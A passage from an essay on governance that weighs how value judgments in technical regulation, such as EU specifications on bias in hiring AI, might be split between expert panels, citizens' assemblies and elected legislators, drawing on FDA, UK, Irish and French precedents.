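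The balance requirement is also hard to enforce, because the Act does not define balance and some judges have doubted that courts can review it. Open meetings also give companies another way to apply pressure. One FDA committee voted against flibanserin, a drug for low sexual desire in women, and a later one voted for it. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *FDA Advisory Committees and Industry-Funded Patient Advocacy* reports that many speakers at an open hearing urged approval after accepting travel expenses or other money from the manufacturer, Sprout, or while representing groups in a coalition campaigning for the drug. Sprout had also submitted new trials, so the campaign may not explain the change. The open hearing did at least let the public see who spoke.

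### Who should weigh the values?

A panel with no industry ties still has no mandate to decide how many wrongful rejections are acceptable, because that is a choice about values. Its members also have their own convictions. The National Academies' report on FDA committees, *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, distinguishes financial conflicts from "intellectual bias", a strong prior commitment to one view. The AI panel includes Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS, 2026), an American non-profit that warns of catastrophic risks from AI. Five members belong or used to belong to one Cambridge research centre, according to the University of Cambridge. Such people may be right about the risks, but they would probably accept more false alarms than an average voter to avoid missing a real danger, and nobody could exclude them for their opinions without losing their expertise.

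The Commission has a separate group of ethics experts, the Ethics Advice Mechanism, which published its advice on AI, *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, in November 2026. Ethicists can clarify a choice, but they are also unelected.

Britain has tried dividing the work between experts and elected politicians. In the 2010s it considered allowing mitochondrial donation, which uses a donor's egg to prevent some inherited diseases and gives the child a small amount of the donor's DNA. The fertility regulator asked an expert panel whether the techniques were safe, and consulted the public separately on the ethics. The panel found no evidence that the techniques were unsafe, but wanted further experiments. In February 2015 the House of Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128, with members free to vote as they wished. The regulations were detailed rules under an existing law,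 much like an EU implementing act, but every member's vote was public. The division was imperfect, because the panel still had to judge how much evidence was enough to call the techniques "not unsafe".

On abortion, Ireland put the value judgments to ordinary citizens first. In 2016 and 2017, an assembly of 99 people, selected to reflect the population, spent five weekends on the issue, hearing from doctors, lawyers and campaigners on both sides. In its votes, 64% supported abortion without restriction as to reason, which went further than many politicians had expected. A parliamentary committee then examined the recommendations, and in a 2018 referendum 66% of voters voted to remove the constitutional ban. The assembly judged public opinion better than the politicians had, and the referendum gave its conclusions an authority that a random sample of citizens lacks.

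Without such a commitment, a government can reject or weaken a panel's proposals, as happened with France's Citizens' Convention on Climate. In 2020 its 150 members made 149 proposals, which President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on "without filter". He rejected three outright, and the government weakened others. When the members met again to judge the government's response, they gave it an average score of 3.3 out of 10.

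Citizens can also handle technical trade-offs in AI. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues (2021) reported on two British citizens' juries, in each of which 18 people met for five days. The jurors chose between AI systems that were more accurate and ones that could better explain their decisions. They preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidney transplants. For hiring and criminal justice, they valued explanations at least as highly as accuracy, partly because explanations help people find and correct bias. With only 36 jurors, the study is better evidence that citizens can do this work than of what the public wants.

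An EU specification on bias in hiring software could follow the same division. Experts would set out three or four limits on wrongful rejections and explain how each would affect applicants and employers, and citizens or elected politicians would choose one. The scientific panel could supply only part of the facts, because it focuses on general-purpose models and helps with other systems mainly when national authorities ask. Whoever selects the experts and words the options could still steer the result, so the experts would need to declare their interests, as panel members do.

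A citizens' assembly suits a question that will come up in many measures, such as how to weigh accuracy against explanation. The Commission has some experience with this approach. In 2023 it asked about 140 randomly selected citizens for recommendations on virtual worlds. An assembly is too slow and expensive to hold for each specification, and the French convention cost more than €5 million. A parliamentary vote on a few prepared options would be much cheaper, and the Commons debate on mitochondrial donation took only 90 minutes.
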